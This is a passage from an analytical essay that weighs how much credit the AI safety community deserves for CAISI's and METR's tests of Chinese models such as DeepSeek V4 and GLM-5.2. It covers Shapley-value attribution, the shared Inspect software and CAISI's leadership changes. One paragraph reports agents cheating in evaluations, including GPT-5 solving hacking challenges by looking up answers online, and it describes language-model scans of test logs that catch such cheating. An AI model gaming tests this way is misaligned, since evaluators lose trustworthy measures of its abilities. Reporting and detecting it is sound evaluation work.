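The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the gains of joint work, assigns all of the credit. It averages the amount each cause adds when it comes first and the amount it adds when it comes second. The community adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its share is 0.375. Rivalry adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its share is 0.475. The shares add up to 0.85, the combined effect of the two causes.

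The Shapley value is a fair way to divide praise, but it can mislead a donor. If either cause would be enough to produce the test on its own, each gets half the credit, even though funding one of them changes nothing. Each also gets half if the test needs both causes, but then withdrawing the money would stop the test. A donor deciding what to fund next year needs to know what the next grant would change, regardless of how much credit the community deserves for past tests.

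CAISI's tests of Chinese models probably have some features of both cases. Congress and the White House supplied the money and the order to test, which no team could have replaced. The skills were easier to replace, because universities and security firms also had some of them. Credit for METR's DeepSeek tests is simpler to assign, because the AI safety community supplied the money, the staff and the motive.

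### Shared staff and software

A skeptic could object that this kind of history proves only that there was contact. People change jobs, and testers use whatever tools are available. If Christiano worked at the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI later tested DeepSeek, it doesn't follow that he was the reason.

The objection is a good one for Inspect. UK AISI released the software under an open-source license on May 10, 2024, so that anyone, including other governments, could use it (AI Safety Institute, 2024). CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect to test GLM-5.2, and ran DeepSeek V4 through its agent tasks with Inspect's built-in agent. But CAISI could have written its own software or used another tool, such as Vivaria, which METR published three months after Inspect came out. Inspect probably saved CAISI weeks of work and made its results easier to compare with Britain's, though CAISI would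 probably have tested DeepSeek without it.

It is also hard to tell from the software who influenced whom. J.J. Allaire, who led the development of Inspect, had founded the statistics software company RStudio. METR, a nonprofit, helped advise the British taskforce in 2023 and now runs its own tests on infrastructure built around Inspect, the British government's tool.

Two groups can use similar methods without having been in contact. METR and CAISI both used language models to search their test records for cheating in 2025. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three hacking challenges by looking up the answers online. CAISI could have copied the idea from METR, but it could also have come up with it independently, because anyone who runs thousands of agent tests will find that some agents cheat and that there are too many records for people to read.

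Staff are better evidence than software, because they choose what to test and how. But it would also help to know whether the tests continued when people with ties to the community were no longer in charge, and events in 2026 provide a rough check. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. It replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, before Burns had finished joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean, became acting head.

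CAISI published its reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 while Fall was director, and its GLM-5.3 assessment under Raman. Evidently, it didn't need a director from the safety community to test Chinese models. The tests may still have needed the community, because an institute can keep using methods after the people who introduced them have left. The V4 and GLM-5.2 reports don't name the staff who ran the tests, so outsiders can't tell how many had worked at METR or similar groups.

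The AI safety community probably has less influence over CAISI now than it did in 2024. In October 2026 the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House's science adviser and its cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had already invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. If CAISI publishes another test of a Chinese model, it will probably be because those two men want it to. METR doesn't need their permission to resume its own autonomy tests of Chinese models, and it has the money to do so.
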